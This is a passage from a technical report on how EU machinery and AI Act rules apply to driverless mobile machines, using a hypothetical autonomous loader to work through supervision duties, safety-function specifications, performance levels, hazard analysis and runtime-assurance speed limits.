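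*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The stated reasons were overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector. Only three parts of the Act now apply in full to high-risk AI in machinery: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Article 14 is not among them, though it had never bound a machinery manufacturer in practice because the high-risk requirements had not yet begun to apply.

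The Omnibus requires the European Commission to fill the gap with delegated acts, which the Commission uses to change non-essential parts of a law. These acts must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's whole section of requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The European Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within two months, a period they can extend by another two.

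The Commission must reflect these requirements and keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but it need not copy them word for word. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the requirements to machinery.

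The list of provisions to be reflected omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires a company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the loader example, that duty would have fallen on the yard's operator. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, so rules on the supervisor's training will have to come from workplace safety law. An EU directive on work equipment already requires employers to train workers who use machines, but it was not written with remote supervisors in mind.

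A loader that goes on the market in spring 2027 will therefore have to meet the current Annex III, including the supervisory function and the travel rules, but no direct equivalent of Article 14. This gap will last about eighteen months unless the Commission acts early.

### When an AI-based runtime layer is a safety component

The delegated acts will cover only AI that counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. AI can qualify by being a safety component of a machine. In the Omnibus, the European Union redefined a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

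The provider decides what the intended purpose is, which gives it some control over the classification. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not count. But an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts anyway, so relabelling it does not help the provider. The definition would probably apply to the loader's parts as follows:

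| Part of the loader | Safety component under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Trained network that detects people and triggers the brakes | Yes, because preventing injury is its purpose |
| AI that raises the speed limit when the yard seems empty | Yes, if a wrong estimate could endanger someone, even if the maker calls it performance optimisation |
| AI route planner in the main controller | Open to argument |
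| Fixed distance check without AI | Yes, but it is not an AI system, so the AI requirements do not apply |
| AI that schedules battery charging | No, unless its failure could endanger someone |

The route planner is the hardest case. Its purpose is to move material, but a bad route can take the loader towards a person. The manufacturer can argue that a planner failure endangers nobody because an independent runtime layer would stop the loader. An authority could reply that the layer has limits and that the planner's errors create the situations the layer has to handle. The more clearly the manufacturer can show that the layer works whatever the planner does, the stronger its argument is. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as an engineering reason to keep the layer separate and simple.

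The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act, since the component must also be independently placed on the market. A runtime layer that the loader's manufacturer builds for its own machine is therefore not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, but it can be one under the AI Act. The AI Act's definition determines whether the future AI requirements apply.

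Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if the product also falls under rules that provide for assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation provides for such assessment where safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. A network that learns while the loader works clearly fits the term. Whether a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes also fits is debatable, because its behaviour came from data but no longer changes.

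### Guidance still in preparation

The Commission is writing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that should settle some of these questions, although it will not be legally binding. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), which drafts the guide, reported a wide variety of positions on AI-powered safety functions and had not yet started on autonomous mobile machinery. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a regularly updated page from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and parts of the rules on control systems. The texts on autonomous machines and AI safety functions were still unfinished.

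The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the delegated acts by mid-November 2026. In May it published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the guidelines confirm the new deadlines, but the Commission wrote them before Parliament and Council had adopted the new definition of a safety component. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the European construction equipment industry, describes a review of technical standards for gaps on AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. Where the Commission finds a gap, it plans to cite the existing standard with restrictions.

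### Does the law let a machine replace a person who would intervene?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. The legal category of autonomous mobile machinery assumes safety functions that work without constant human involvement.
2. The machine's control system must perform those functions itself.
3. The law does not expect the supervisor to watch continuously.
4. No other rule requires a person who can intervene in time against every danger.

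The legal definition supports the claim about the category, but it covers "all the essential safety functions" without listing them, so the manufacturer has to identify them in its risk assessment. If the manufacturer overlooks a danger, the machine will have no automatic protection against it.

The argument does not need the strong claim that the control system must perform the functions. The law requires automatic protection for travelling autonomous machines, but that rule is in the part of Annex III on moving machines. The manufacturer therefore has to work out protection from the bucket under the general rules of chapter 1, which allow guards, protective devices or both.

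That the law does not expect continuous watching follows from the words "non permanent", and the ergonomic principle against lengthy concentration supports it.

The most contestable claim is that no other rule requires timely human intervention. It holds only for dangers that an adequate safety function covers, so it cannot justify removing the supervisor altogether. Two rules seem to contradict the claim. One requires that the supervisor receive alerts about dangerous situations that require intervention, but a danger that the machine handles reliably is not one of them. The other requires that it be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine, but it does not mention a person or a time limit.

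### Does the law still require a person who can oversee and stop the machine?

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. An autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function.
2. That function must include a remote stop.
3. Someone must be available to use it.
4. That person must be able to stop the machine in time to prevent the accident.

The claim that the law requires a supervisory function is sound, apart from the unexplained words "where relevant", because the machine must not run without one. The claim that it requires a remote stop is nearly as well supported. The wording limits the supervisor to stopping, starting and moving the machine to safety, which does not strictly require the manufacturer to provide all of these orders. But a supervisory function without a stop would be of little use to a person whom the machine alerts to danger. The alerts also imply that a person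 must be available, so the supervisor may look away but not be absent for the whole shift.

The text of Annex III does not require the supervisor to stop the machine in time. Such a requirement would also contradict the definition of supervision, since nobody who watches from time to time can respond to every danger within 1.2 seconds. The best support for it is the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act, an article the Commission must reflect in Annex III. On a strict reading, oversight is not effective if the stop always comes too late.

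Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's autonomy and context, and aims it particularly at risks that remain after other measures. For the example loader, the supervisor's oversight is effective against the oil leak and an unsafe restart, but no interface could make it effective against the worker who steps out 15 m ahead. The Regulation creates a legal category for autonomous machines and allows detection devices as their protection. If the Commission required timely human intervention even in cases like the worker's, manufacturers could hardly sell autonomous machines that move at a useful speed among people. A rule that strict therefore seems unlikely, but the Commission could still demand more of the supervisor's display, alerts or stop control than Annex III does now.

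The two cases therefore conflict only over whether a person must be able to act in time against every danger, and the case for automatic protection is stronger there. A manufacturer has to provide automatic protection that is adequate without the supervisor. It also has to give the supervisor a view of the machine, alerts and a working stop. It cannot use a better camera system to make up for a scanner that detects people too late, or leave out the supervisory function because it has a better scanner.

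### Rules outside the EU

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal workplace law mainly binds employers, who must guard dangerous machines and keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces it, has no standard specifically for robots. State rules can be stricter. With narrow exceptions, California has long required an operator at the controls of farm equipment moving under its own power, so an automatic layer cannot replace the driver there, however well it works.

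Great Britain's rules for machine makers date from 2008 and implemented the EU's 2006 Directive, which had no category for autonomous mobile machinery. Separately, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to prevent access to dangerous parts or to stop those parts before any part of a person enters the danger zone. The regulations do not specify whether a person or a device must stop the parts, but whichever does must act in time. Remote-controlled machines that are dangerous in motion must also stop automatically when they leave their control range. Northern Ireland still follows EU product rules for machinery, and an assessment submitted to the Northern Ireland Assembly reports that industry received the 2026 Omnibus well.

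Most Australian states have adopted model work health and safety regulations that cover industrial robots and other automatically operated machinery. If an automatic start could endanger people, the business must control access to the area at all times. It can isolate the area or use interlocked guards, then presence-sensing devices if a risk remains, and then a permit system for anyone who enters. Mining regulators have also issued their own guidance, such as Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining. Large mines rely heavily on keeping people away from driverless trucks, which resembles the EU's option of an enclosed zone. The example yard cannot do this without closing the loader's area to everyone on foot.

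## Turning the supervisor's jobs into safety requirements

EU law sets no detection distance, stopping time or failure rate for a loader's automatic protection. The manufacturer has to work these out and write them into a safety requirements specification, the document that engineers build and test against. The work has four steps:

1. List everything the driver or supervisor did to keep people safe, including tasks nobody wrote down.
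2. Name the hazardous event that each task prevented.
3. For each event that a person cannot prevent in time, write a safety function with a trigger, a reaction, a time limit, a safe state and operating limits.
4. Decide how reliably the function must work.

Later steps do not correct a mistake made in the first three. If a safety function guards against the wrong event, expensive components will not fix it. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) warns in *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) that a control system reduces risk only if its designers defined the safety function correctly from the outset.

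### Listing what the person did

A loader driver's job description might include driving, loading and reporting defects. It is unlikely to include slowing down before a stockpile because people tend to come around it, or parking the loader when the brake pedal feels soft. Drivers do these things out of habit and may leave them out when asked to list their tasks.

Analysts therefore need several sources. They can ride along for a few shifts, read near-miss reports, and ask people who work near the machine what they rely on the driver to do. If a supervisor already watches a driverless machine, the company can log every intervention and the reason for it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise for a two-armed robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot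 hold these patients because of the radiation. The researchers mapped the procedure step by step with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives before they looked for hazards.

For the example loader, part of the inventory might look like this:

| What the driver or supervisor did | Event it prevented | Who prevents it now |
|---|---|---|
| Braked when someone stepped out | Loader hits a person ahead | Runtime layer stops the loader |
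| Slowed down before a stockpile (unwritten) | Someone appears too close for the loader to stop | Runtime layer limits speed where the view is short |
| Drove more slowly after rain (unwritten) | Loader slides further than expected | Runtime layer limits speed on wet ground |
| Noticed a soft brake pedal (unwritten) | Brakes are too weak in an emergency | Runtime layer checks the braking and stops the loader if it is weak |
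| Caught a worker's eye before driving past (unwritten) | Worker steps out, believing the driver has seen him | No full replacement |
| Responded to the oil level alarm | Leak grows into a fire or a hydraulic failure | Supervisor |
| Checked the area before a restart | Loader moves off beside a mechanic | Supervisor, with detection as a second check |

The supervisor still handles the oil leak and the restart, because there is time for both. Eye contact is harder to turn into a requirement. A signal lamp can indicate that the loader has detected someone, but a worker may not look at the lamp or understand it. The manufacturer should therefore assume that the worker keeps walking, which is also the assumption in the separation distance formula.

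The supervisor's broadest job, handling unexpected events, cannot be turned into a safety function, because nobody can specify a trigger for an event without first describing it.

### Writing a complete safety function

"The loader shall detect people reliably and stop in good time" is useless as a requirement because no test could show that a loader fails it. ISO 13849-1, the basic standard for safety functions in machine controls, has required much more detail since its 2023 edition. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists thirteen items that the definition of a safety function must cover, including the trigger, the reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for a restart. The following table applies that list to the example loader's most urgent function. The values are again assumptions.

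| Item | Requirement for the example loader |
|---|---|
| Name | Stop for a person ahead |
| Trigger | A person in the loader's direction of travel is 13 m away or closer |
| Reaction | Cut the drive and brake fully |
| Time limit | Brakes act within 0.5 s; standstill within 2.5 s on dry ground and 3.5 s on wet ground |
| Safe state | Loader stands still with brakes applied and bucket halted |
| Operating limits | Up to 4 m/s on dry ground and 3 m/s on wet ground; level yard; people on foot at up to 1.6 m/s |
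| Operating modes | Every mode in which the loader drives itself, including moves that the supervisor orders |
| Interfaces | The main controller learns of the stop but cannot delay or cancel it |
| Priority | Overrides every other travel command |
| Response to a fault | A fault in the sensors or the logic stops the loader |
| Loss of power | Springs apply the brakes |
| Expected demand | Several times a day |
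| Restart | Supervisor authorises it once the area is clear |
| Sector rules | Any stricter value in a standard for this type of machine |
| Required reliability | Performance level d or e, depending on the risk graph |

The trigger distance comes from the separation distance formula, which gives 11 m on dry ground at 4 m/s. On wet ground, the distance needed at that speed exceeds the sensors' 15 m range, so the requirement lowers the speed to 3 m/s. At 3 m/s, the loader travels 1.5 m before the brakes act and 4.5 m while braking, and the person walks 5.6 m. Adding the 1 m margin gives 12.6 m, which is rounded up to 13 m and used for both surfaces.

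The time limit has two parts because engineers use "response time" in two senses. In this report, response time ends when the brakes act. DGUV describes the standard's response time as ending when the machine reaches its safe state, which for the loader means standstill. A supplier who read 2.5 seconds as the time allowed before braking would let the loader run for 2 extra seconds and travel 8 m further.

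Expected demand is in the list because ISO 13849-1 covers only safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year. For rarer events, such as a response to fire, DGUV refers to the IEC 61508 series.

The 2023 edition requires designers to consider practical use when they define a safety function and to minimise any motive for defeating it. If the loader stops for everyone within 13 m of a busy canteen path, someone will eventually tape over a sensor. In this yard, moving the footpath might do more for safety than installing a better scanner.

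### Setting the required reliability with the risk graph

ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). An annex offers a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions, for choosing the required level:

- Severity: is the likely injury slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal?
- Exposure: are people in danger seldom and briefly, or often or for a long time?
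- Avoidance: can someone still avoid the harm under certain conditions, or is that scarcely possible?

For a slight injury the answers lead to levels a to c. For a serious one they lead to these levels:

| Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Frequent or long | d | e |

A 12-tonne loader can kill, and people cross the yard all day. The required performance level is therefore d if harm can be avoided and e if it cannot.

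The graph is only an aid. In IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a presentation on the new edition, the safety consultant Doug Nix stresses that the annex is not a risk assessment method, so the manufacturer has to know the hazards before using it. DGUV adds that the annex applies only where no product standard has set the level.

### Whether supervision counts towards avoidance

The 2023 edition replaced a loose judgement about avoidance with a scoring table. According to Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a German maker of safety equipment, the assessor scores five factors as A, B or C:

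| Factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the machine | Specialist | Layperson | not available |
| Speed of the dangerous part | Low or very low | Medium | High |
| Physical chance of avoiding the hazard | At least half of cases | Fewer than half | None |
| Chance of noticing the hazard | At least half of cases | Fewer than half | None |
| Complexity of operation | Low, or no interaction | Medium to high | not available |

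Avoidance counts as scarcely possible if there is at least one C or three Bs, and as possible if there is no C and at most one B. If there are two Bs and no C, the assessor decides.

Supervision is not one of the five factors, and DGUV's account of the new edition names the same five. The Pilz guide also contains a shorter list that includes "operation with or without supervision", but its wording closely follows the older editions, so Pilz appears to have carried it over from them. A manufacturer who uses the 2023 scheme therefore cannot claim a lower grade just because someone supervises the machine.

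Removing a person can still change the grade indirectly, because that person may have affected the chance that someone would notice or avoid the danger. The next table scores the danger to a worker who crosses the loader's route, first with a driver in the cab and then without one. An assessor could reasonably choose other scores.

| Factor | Driver in the cab | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the machine | A | A |
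| Speed, 4 m/s | B | B |
| Physical chance of avoidance | A: worker can step aside or driver can brake | B: only the worker can act |
| Chance of noticing | A: either may see the other | B: only the worker can notice |
| Complexity | A | A |
| Result | One B, level d | Three Bs, level e |

With these scores, removing the driver raises the required performance level from d to e. If the assessor rates 4 m/s as high speed, the required level is e with or without a driver.

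A remote supervisor who needs 5 seconds to respond cannot improve the worker's chances when only 1.2 seconds are available, so the grade is e whether or not the office is staffed. A manufacturer that chose grade d because the loader was "supervised" would have set the grade too low.

According to DGUV's 2017 report, the assessor starts from a machine with no protective measures. A camera, an alarm and a person hired to watch them are protective measures, so on that reasoning they should not reduce the risk they are supposed to address. The manufacturer might object that risk assessment counts human as well as technical possibilities of avoiding harm, which DGUV acknowledges in the same report. Anyone who counts the supervisor for that reason has to show that a slow but realistic response arrives in time.

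The standard also allows a reduction of one level if the hazardous event is improbable. According to DGUV, the probability is normally assumed to be 100%, and the 2023 edition requires a documented justification for anything lower but no longer specifies how to estimate the probability. If the loader's maker justified a lower value by arguing that the main controller steers round people so well that dangerous encounters are rare, the runtime layer's reliability would depend on the very software whose errors it has to catch.

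Equipment that meets level e is also hard to find. The laser scanners used on mobile machines to detect people typically reach level d. The maker can combine different sensors, or reduce the risk so that the graph gives a lower level. If the loader drove at walking pace, speed might score A, which would leave two Bs and at least a case for level d, but the loader would move less material.

### What levels d and e mean in numbers

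Part of each performance level is a limit on dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the machine without the safety function. The standard IEC 62061 covers the same ground with safety integrity levels, or SIL, and the two scales line up:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours per dangerous failure | Level in IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | SIL 2 |
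| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | SIL 3 |

If the example loader works 4,000 hours a year, a function at the weak end of level d fails dangerously about once in 250 years. A company with 250 such loaders should then expect one such failure a year, or one every ten years if the function is at the weak end of level e. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way before a test or repair reveals the fault.

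The figure applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, and engineers normally add the rates of its parts. If the scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the control unit 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is level d. Better brakes will not bring this chain to level e, because the scanner alone exceeds the limit for that level.

Failure rates and performance levels look more exact than they are. Nix argues in the IEEE presentation that the 2023 rules on ordinary industrial controllers allow two calculations for the same circuit, and that the results differ by more than a factor of ten in failure rate and by at least one performance level. He is one critic, and DGUV considers the same edition clearer and easier to use. Still, a manufacturer who buys a component rated performance level d should ask how the supplier calculated the rating.

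### Functions that break and functions that are inadequate

Suppose a worker walks out from behind a stockpile 8 m ahead of the loader. The scanner detects him at once and the brakes act after half a second, but the loader still hits him, because at 4 m/s it needs 10 m of separation from a walking person, even without the margin. Every component worked as designed, so the collision would have happened whether the function was rated level a or level e.

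The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk that remains when nothing has broken but the function is insufficient for the situation. The braking delay in Uber's test car in Tempe is an example, because Uber had designed it in. The standard applies to road vehicles, so a loader manufacturer can borrow its approach but gains no legal standing by doing so.

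Scanner failures and blocked views need different remedies. To guard against a failure, the manufacturer can add a second scanner, test both automatically and stop the loader when they disagree. But a second scanner on the same bumper would not detect a worker behind a stockpile, because the stockpile blocks both. The requirement has to change, for example to specify a lower speed, a sensor in another place or a rule that keeps stockpiles away from footpaths.

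Errors that designers build in, such as a wrong formula in the software or a specification that omits reversing, fall between the two. ISO 13849-1 requires measures against these systematic faults. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition also requires a functional safety plan and a review of the specification before design begins. A reviewer can easily notice that the requirement for the loader omits reversing. The problem with the stockpile is harder to find, because nothing in the requirement points to it.

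ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Analysis helps with the hazardous situations that designers could have known about. For the rest, the manufacturer depends on testing and on experience in use.

### Finding inadequate functions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older methods, such as the failure modes analysis that Dassa describes at CERN, ask how each part might fail. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part is sound. The analysts proceed as follows:

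1. They state the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, for instance a moving loader too close to a person.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. In the yard the supervisor gives orders to the loader, the main controller and the runtime layer both act on the drive and brakes, and sensors report to both.
3. They ask of each command when it would be unsafe to omit it, when it would be unsafe to give it, when it would come too early or too late, and when it would end too soon or last too long.
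4. They work out how each unsafe command could arise, including through wrong or missing information, and write a requirement to prevent it.

Applied to the command "brake", the third step turns up several gaps in the requirement for the loader:

| Unsafe case | Example in the yard | Added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | A mechanic lies on the ground below the scanner's beam | Sensors must detect a person lying down |
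| Command harmful | Full braking with a raised, loaded bucket tips the loader forward | Loader may travel only with the bucket low |
| Command too late | A worker comes round a stockpile 8 m ahead | At most 3 m/s on dry ground and 2 m/s on wet ground where the view ends at 8 m |
| Command ends too soon | The worker steps back behind the stockpile and the loader drives on | Brakes stay applied until the supervisor authorises a restart |

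None of these cases involves a broken part. The speed limits in the third row again follow from the separation distance formula, which gives 7.95 m for 3 m/s on dry ground and 8.0 m for 2 m/s on wet ground. These limits also quantify the driver's unwritten habit of slowing down before a stockpile. If the inventory missed that habit, analysts have another chance to find it during STPA.

Stefanakos and colleagues combined STPA with SHARD, which examines the information passed between parts of a system. For each item, analysts ask what would happen if it never arrived, arrived without reason, came early, came late or had the wrong value. The last question applies to the loader's scanner, which might place a person at 14 m when he is at 10 m. In the X-ray robot, the researchers found that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, without any component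 failing. They turned these hazards into requirements that depend less on people acting at exactly the right moment.

That result comes from an early prototype. It is evidence that such an analysis finds hazards, but it does not measure how many accidents the new requirements prevent. The researchers also note that SHARD depends on the analysts' imagination and on whether the finished system matches the design they studied. STPA has the same weakness. If none of the analysts knows that workers sometimes lie under the loader to look for leaks, the first row of the table stays empty, so it helps to include a mechanic in the analysis.

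### Which standards a manufacturer can rely on

A manufacturer may use any sound method. However, if it builds a machine to a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Each citation applies to a particular edition of the standard under a particular law.

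The Commission cited the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 under the old Machinery Directive on 15 May 2024, according to IBF Solutions' *New EN ISO 13849-1:2023*. The 2015 edition is due to keep its presumption of conformity until 15 May 2027, but Pilz points out that the overlap will be shorter because the Directive ends in January 2027. IEC 62061 is also harmonised under the Directive.

In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to draft new standards and revise old ones for the Regulation. IBF Solutions gives 20 January 2026 as the deadline for adopting them. The work is late, and IBF Solutions reports that even the new edition of ISO 13855, the source of the walking speed in the separation distance formula, is mapped only to the Directive. The maker of a loader sold in spring 2027 can still use these standards as good engineering practice, but has to show for itself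 how they meet the new rules on autonomous machines.

ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, is the most delayed. The 2010 edition remains in force and is cited under the Directive. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* describes two failed drafts, one from around the turn of 2025 and one from late 2025, and a third that went out for comment in August 2026. According to DIN, the national standards body, the German consultation on the third draft closed on 14 September.

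The third draft's changes include a definition of "indirect control" as starting, stopping or changing machine functions from a place without a direct view of the parts, which covers remote supervision from an office. Designers should also consider unintended behaviour that an AI component develops by itself, and the draft refers them to an existing technical report for details.

The main dispute is over "tolerable risk". The draft defines it as a level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least in line with the law. A flow chart lets the designer stop reducing risk once it is tolerable. *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), slides that IBF Solutions attributes to the French Ministry of Labour, objects that manufacturers could then accept risks they were able to reduce. For example, the maker of a driverless loader could argue that its machine is no more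 dangerous than one with a driver and decline to lower its speed, even though that would make it safer. According to IBF Solutions, the third draft keeps the flow chart unchanged, and France had said it would vote no again if the point was not settled.

Three sector standards come closer to driverless machines:

- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. It sets performance level d for the detection of people, so a truck maker who follows it does not need the risk graph for that function.
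- ISO 17757, from 2019, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining. It is the closest match for the example loader.
- The ISO 18497 series, which replaced a single standard in 2024, covers partly automated and autonomous farm machines. Its four parts deal with design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones and validation.

Two accepted routes can lead to different grades for a similar danger. The truck standard supports level d, whereas the graph gave level e for the driverless loader. A maker of yard loaders could cite the truck standard to justify level d, but would have to explain why people in an open yard can avoid its machine as easily as warehouse staff can avoid a truck.

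Before relying on the presumption for any of the three, a manufacturer has to find the exact edition in the Commission's list. For the Directive, that list is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which the Commission amends regularly.

### The draft standards on AI

Standards for the AI Act are at an earlier stage. According to IBF Solutions, the first to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, on 14 October 2026. The planned standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) are uncited drafts. None of these three documents gives a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation. The software clause of ISO 13849-1 permits AI in safety functions but sets no specific requirements for it.

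The draft on human oversight is the most relevant to the loader. In February 2026, the German electrical engineering association VDE still expected human oversight to share a document with logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). By August it had a separate part, which DIN published for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That draft distinguishes review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers the time available to react, tests for automation bias, and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

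The committee has therefore recognised that some dangers leave a person no time to act, and it treats them as part of risk management. That fits a specification in which the loader's maker records the 1.2 seconds available, the 5 seconds a supervisor needs and the automatic function that acts because the supervisor cannot respond in time. The committee may still change the draft.

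## Building a protective layer with fixed limits

The example loader has to brake for a person 13 m ahead even when its main controller is wrong, so the runtime layer needs its own limits. In the simplest version, the manufacturer calculates all the limits in advance, and the machine never changes them while working.

### The four parts

The most common arrangement is the Simplex architecture. It belongs to a wider family of methods that aerospace engineers call runtime assurance, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a tutorial on both. A Simplex design has four parts:

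- The main controller proposes commands, such as "keep driving at 4 m/s". Nobody has to prove that these commands are safe.
- The monitor measures a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest person, and compares them with a limit.
- The fallback is a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. For the loader it is full braking with the bucket halted.
- The switch sends either the main controller's command or the fallback's command to the drive and brakes.

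The layer repeats the same cycle many times a second. The main controller proposes a command, and the monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety after carrying out that command for one more cycle. If so, the switch lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over. In a latched design, it keeps control until a separate release condition holds, which for the loader is the supervisor's authorisation.

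The safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. For example, the loader's maker could update the route planner without re-verifying the protective layer, provided the sensors, brakes and limits stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with such a layer.

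The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for this architecture, F3269, which covers unmanned aircraft. Its second edition also allows designs that correct commands instead of switching.

F-16 fighter jets have used one such layer, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Much like the loader's supervisor, the instructor noticed the danger early and understood it but could not act on it.

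### When to switch

A machine can meet every safety rule even when an accident has become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore test whether the fallback can still succeed, because a test for contact alone would come too late.

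Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback would keep the machine safe from that point on. The machine must therefore switch to the fallback while its state is still recoverable. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, places the switching point at the edge of the recoverable region.

For the loader, the separation distance marks that edge. The table compares two triggers for a loader moving at 4 m/s on dry ground while a person walks towards it.

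| | Trigger at 11 m | Trigger at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the brakes act, 0.5 s later | 8.2 m | 5.2 m |
| Gap needed while the loader brakes | 7.2 m | 7.2 m |
| Result | Loader stops 1 m from the person | Loader hits the person at about 1.6 m/s |

With the 8 m trigger, the loader makes contact 1.7 seconds after the trigger activates. By then its kinetic energy has fallen to about 16 kilojoules, a sixth of what it started with, but a 12-tonne machine at walking pace can still crush someone.

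The 8 m trigger would still pass a careless test that uses only a stationary dummy in the loader's path, because the loader stops in 6 m, 2 m short of the dummy. The fault shows up only when the dummy moves towards the loader at walking speed.

The gap can also shrink between the monitor's measurements, by up to 0.56 m if it measures every 0.1 seconds. The usual remedy, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of one cycle. The loader's response time already includes 0.3 seconds for detection, so its engineers have to check whether this covers the wait between measurements. If it does not, the trigger has to move out to about 11.6 m.

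A single threshold can also cause chatter, meaning rapid switching. If the measured distance flickers between 10.9 and 11.1 m, the brakes go on and off. A latched stop or a release distance well beyond the trigger distance prevents this.

### Five kinds of limit

Most fixed limits on moving machines take one of five forms, and a machine can combine several of them.

| Limit | What the layer does | What it has to measure |
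|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Brakes fully when a person comes too close | Distance to people |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Lowers the speed limit as people come closer | Distance to people, own speed |
| Geofence | Stops the machine before a line on the map | Own position, own speed |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Keeps a gap that depends on how others may reasonably behave | Position and speed of other road users, own speed |
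| Control barrier function | Corrects a command just enough to keep it safe | All the quantities in the safety condition |

### Protective stops and speed and separation monitoring

A protective stop has one distance and one reaction, so it is the easiest limit to test and to build from components with a high performance level. But the loader treats everyone inside the limit alike. If a worker stands still 10 m ahead, waiting for the loader to pass, the loader stops and cannot restart until the supervisor authorises it.

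In speed and separation monitoring, the machine slows down as a person comes closer and stops only at short range. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical version for a robot arm. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows linearly as a person in that field approaches, and stops when someone enters the protective field.

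The separation distance formula, solved for speed, gives the fastest permissible speed at any distance d. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, state it in a form that, with a person walking at speed w, amounts to

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w

As before, a is the braking rate, T the response time and C the margin. On dry ground the loader's values give these limits:

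| Distance to the person | Highest permissible speed |
|---|---|
| 11 m or more | 4 m/s |
| 8 m | 3 m/s |
| 5.4 m | 2 m/s |
| 3.4 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.8 m or less | Standstill |

With these limits, the loader could drive at 3 m/s past a worker standing 8 m from its route without anyone having to authorise it. However, the speed measurement becomes part of the safety function. A faulty speed sensor could let the loader drive too fast near people, and the sensor's failure rate counts towards the performance level of the whole chain.

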